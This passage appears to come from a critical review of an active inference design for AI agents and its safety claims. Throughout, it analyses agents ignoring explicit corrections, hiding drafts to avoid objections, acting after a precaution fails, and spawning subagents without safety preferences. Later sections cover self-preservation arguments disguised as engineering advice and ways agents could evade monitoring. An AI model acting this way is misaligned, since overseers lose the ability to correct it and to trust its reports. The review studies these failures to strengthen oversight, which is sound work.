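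To find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues changed what Qwen and the gate received in the office tasks.

| What Qwen and the gate received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal risk verdicts with irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
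| Results from trying each action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When the explanations were irrelevant, the gate still blocked the same kinds of action, but Qwen was not given the reason. It remained safe but completed less, so relevant explanations mainly helped it find an acceptable way to finish the work. Reversed forecasts produced the highest safety score, very probably because the agent got almost nothing done and so had few opportunities to break rules, which means a safety score is of little use without a measure of completed work.

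The last row is the most relevant to active inference. Trying an action in a copy of the environment shows its immediate result without prediction, but this made Qwen no safer than ordinary forecasts did. Better predictions of the next step are apparently not enough to make an agent safer, and it also has to anticipate later steps and act on what it learns.

The recordings show agents failing to do this. One agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its work without checking further. Another was about to pour water, tried a suggested precaution, found it impossible, and poured the water anyway.

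A program that scores plans by expected free energy would not ignore forecasts in this way, because the score depends directly on them. This is an advantage of an explicit planner, but it also makes the planner more dependent on accurate forecasts. If the language model's forecasts omit a risk, the score will not account for it.

### Openness to correction

Wen also claims that minimizing surprise makes an agent corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. Wen treats a correction as an unexpected observation, which leads the agent to revise its beliefs. How much it revises them depends on how much it trusts the correction.

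Suppose the report assistant is 99% sure that the user wants the short version. Just before it delivers, the user says, "No, the long one." If the assistant's A array treats such remarks as 90% reliable, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{correction}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} = 0.917$$

The assistant is still 92% sure that the user wants the short version. Delivering immediately scores better than asking when the assistant is more than 90% sure, so it delivers the short version without checking again. It disregards an explicit instruction even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

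The designer can prevent this by setting A so that the assistant treats corrections as almost perfectly reliable, or by having a program enforce corrections whatever the assistant believes. Enforcement is safer when the assistant's model is wrong, but that safety comes from an imposed rule rather than from minimizing surprise.

An agent may also try to avoid being corrected. Suppose the assistant can show the user a draft, and there is a 20% chance that the user will object. If C assigns a probability of 0.02 to an objection and 0.98 to no objection, showing the draft has an expected penalty of 0.799 nats. The user's reaction can provide at most 0.500 nats of information, and subtracting this from the penalty leaves a score of at least 0.298. Hiding the draft scores 0.020, and the assistant hides it because it prefers the lower score.

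If C instead encodes no preference about objections, the penalty is the same either way, and any information from the user's reaction makes showing the draft the better choice. This supports Wen's claim, because curiosity can make an agent welcome oversight, but only if the agent has not learned to dislike objections. An agent that learned its preferences from experience, like some of the agents on the frozen lake, could come to prefer being left alone if people rarely corrected it.

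Wen's laboratory assistant also gives people little special authority. It ranks acting alone above asking a human, which is reasonable when a pH probe is at hand, but it treats the human as just another source of information. The more confident it is, the less it expects to learn by asking, so it is least likely to ask when it is confident, even if it is wrong. If people want to approve certain actions, the design needs a rule that requires their approval.

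### Limits on effort

A common worry about AI is that a system will pursue a harmless goal without limit. Wen mentions the well-known thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips uses everything it can reach to make more. Wen expects active inference agents to learn to stop much earlier. For example, an agent that had spent 15 minutes and a million tokens on a puzzle would put it aside and return to it when it had better skills.

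An agent that stopped on its own would be useful, but this behavior does not follow from minimizing free energy, because the complexity term measures how much the agent's beliefs change, not how much computation it uses. A designer who wants the agent to stop has to set a limit or add a penalty, as with any other kind of agent.

A tight limit could also make an agent less safe. In Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, a limit of a million tokens would allow about seven average tasks without the gate but only one with it. An agent that had to save tokens would have a strong reason to skip safety checks.

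Wen's agents also save effort when their free energy is low. They stop revising their beliefs, and when a task resembles an earlier one, they reuse what worked before. This is efficient if their model is right. But free energy is low whenever the model predicts the agent's observations well. If a new danger at first looked ordinary, free energy would stay low and the agent would carry on when it should reconsider.

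### Can Markov blankets contain errors?

Wen expects the hierarchy of agents to limit errors in three ways. An error in a lower agent cannot spread beyond that agent's Markov blanket unless a higher agent approves. Several agents can check an important decision in parallel. Lower agents inherit their preferences from the agents above them.

A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary and does not limit what actions an agent can take. If an agent can delete files, the damage passes through the blanket like any other effect of its actions. To prevent this, someone has to deny the agent permission to delete files. Requiring a higher agent's approval can also help, as the gate did in the office tasks. Both measures work equally well for agents that are not described in terms of Markov blankets.

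Approval also depends on the higher agent noticing the error. A subordinate that is confidently wrong will have low free energy until an observation contradicts it. Until then, Wen's rules for attention and delegation, which rely on free energy, would give it little scrutiny and perhaps more responsibility.

Parallel checks help most when the agents miss different errors. Suppose each of three agents misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of errors. But if half of each agent's misses come from a weakness in the language model they share, all three will miss at least 5%, or at least 50 times as many.

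Inherited preferences may not last either, since Wen's system can respond to persistent errors by creating agents with different preferences. If a safety preference prevents the system from solving a problem, the easiest solution may be to create an agent without it. Wen suggests including unchangeable safety constraints in the agents' prompts from the start. This would keep the wording fixed, but *Says Block, Still Acts* gives reason to doubt that an agent will always act on a rule it can state.

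### Wen expects agents to seek resources and preserve themselves

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and an agent can't achieve its goal once it is shut down. AI safety researchers therefore expect agents with very different goals to seek resources and try to keep running, a tendency they call instrumental convergence. Wen expects it in this design too. Agents may form coalitions to share knowledge, build reputations and use them to bargain for resources. They may also update themselves cautiously to stay stable. Wen recommends watching for survival strategies in obsolete agents about to be replaced.

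Wen responds to this danger by requiring an agent to write down any such goal as an extension of its core preferences, so that people can read it. The system also keeps a record of each agent's free energy, so that people can check whether the agent has earned its resources and reputation.

Written goals would help if agents described them candidly, but a self-preserving goal can look like ordinary engineering advice. In one of Wen's own examples, an agent reports a 12% error in its colour model and recommends gradual updates to preserve its 92% accuracy at detecting shapes. This may be good advice, or the agent may be arguing against its own replacement. A reader couldn't tell which from the wording and would have to test whether gradual updates work better.

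Free energy records are a weaker safeguard. They measure how well an agent predicted its observations, not what it was trying to achieve. An agent that had gained enough control over its surroundings to make them predictable would have a good record, even though the records should help people catch such agents. A log of an agent's actions, permissions and resource use would be much more informative.

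Wen notes that attackers could also use an agent's readable beliefs to manipulate it or extract sensitive information, and suggests access controls and encryption. These would have to keep attackers out while still letting overseers read everything.

### The tests Wen proposes

Wen suggests adding three safety measures to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the set of grid puzzles used to illustrate the design. The idea comes from AI safety gridworlds, small simulated environments for testing whether agents behave safely:

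- **Correction:** how well an agent responds to human feedback in the middle of a task.
- **Preference drift:** how far an agent moves from its original constraints when it is under pressure to perform.
- **Readability:** how closely an agent's written reasoning resembles a person's.

The first two tests address real weaknesses in the argument, but grid puzzles may be too harmless a setting for them. An agent that only has to recolour squares has little reason to resist correction or abandon a constraint. Such puzzles are also now easy for frontier models, as GPT-6 Astra's result on the later ARC-AGI-3 games suggests. A stronger test would give the agent a task it could finish faster by breaking a rule, then correct the agent when it is confident and nearly done.

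Readability is the wrong thing to test, because the models that Chen and colleagues studied could give a correct, readable verdict while preferring the prohibited action. A better test would change one written belief or preference and check whether the agent's plan changes accordingly. For the report assistant with numerical arrays, one can calculate the right answer in advance. If its initial belief that the user wants the short version rises from 70% to 95%, it should switch from asking the user to delivering that version at once. An agent that keeps its beliefs in sentences should make the same switch when someone edits the corresponding sentence.

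Wen also calls for comparisons with reinforcement learning on the same safety measures. The comparisons should use the same language model, tools and permissions for both agents, and count completed tasks as well as violations. Otherwise, an active inference agent could look safer only because it had fewer permissions or because, like Qwen with reversed forecasts, it got almost nothing done.
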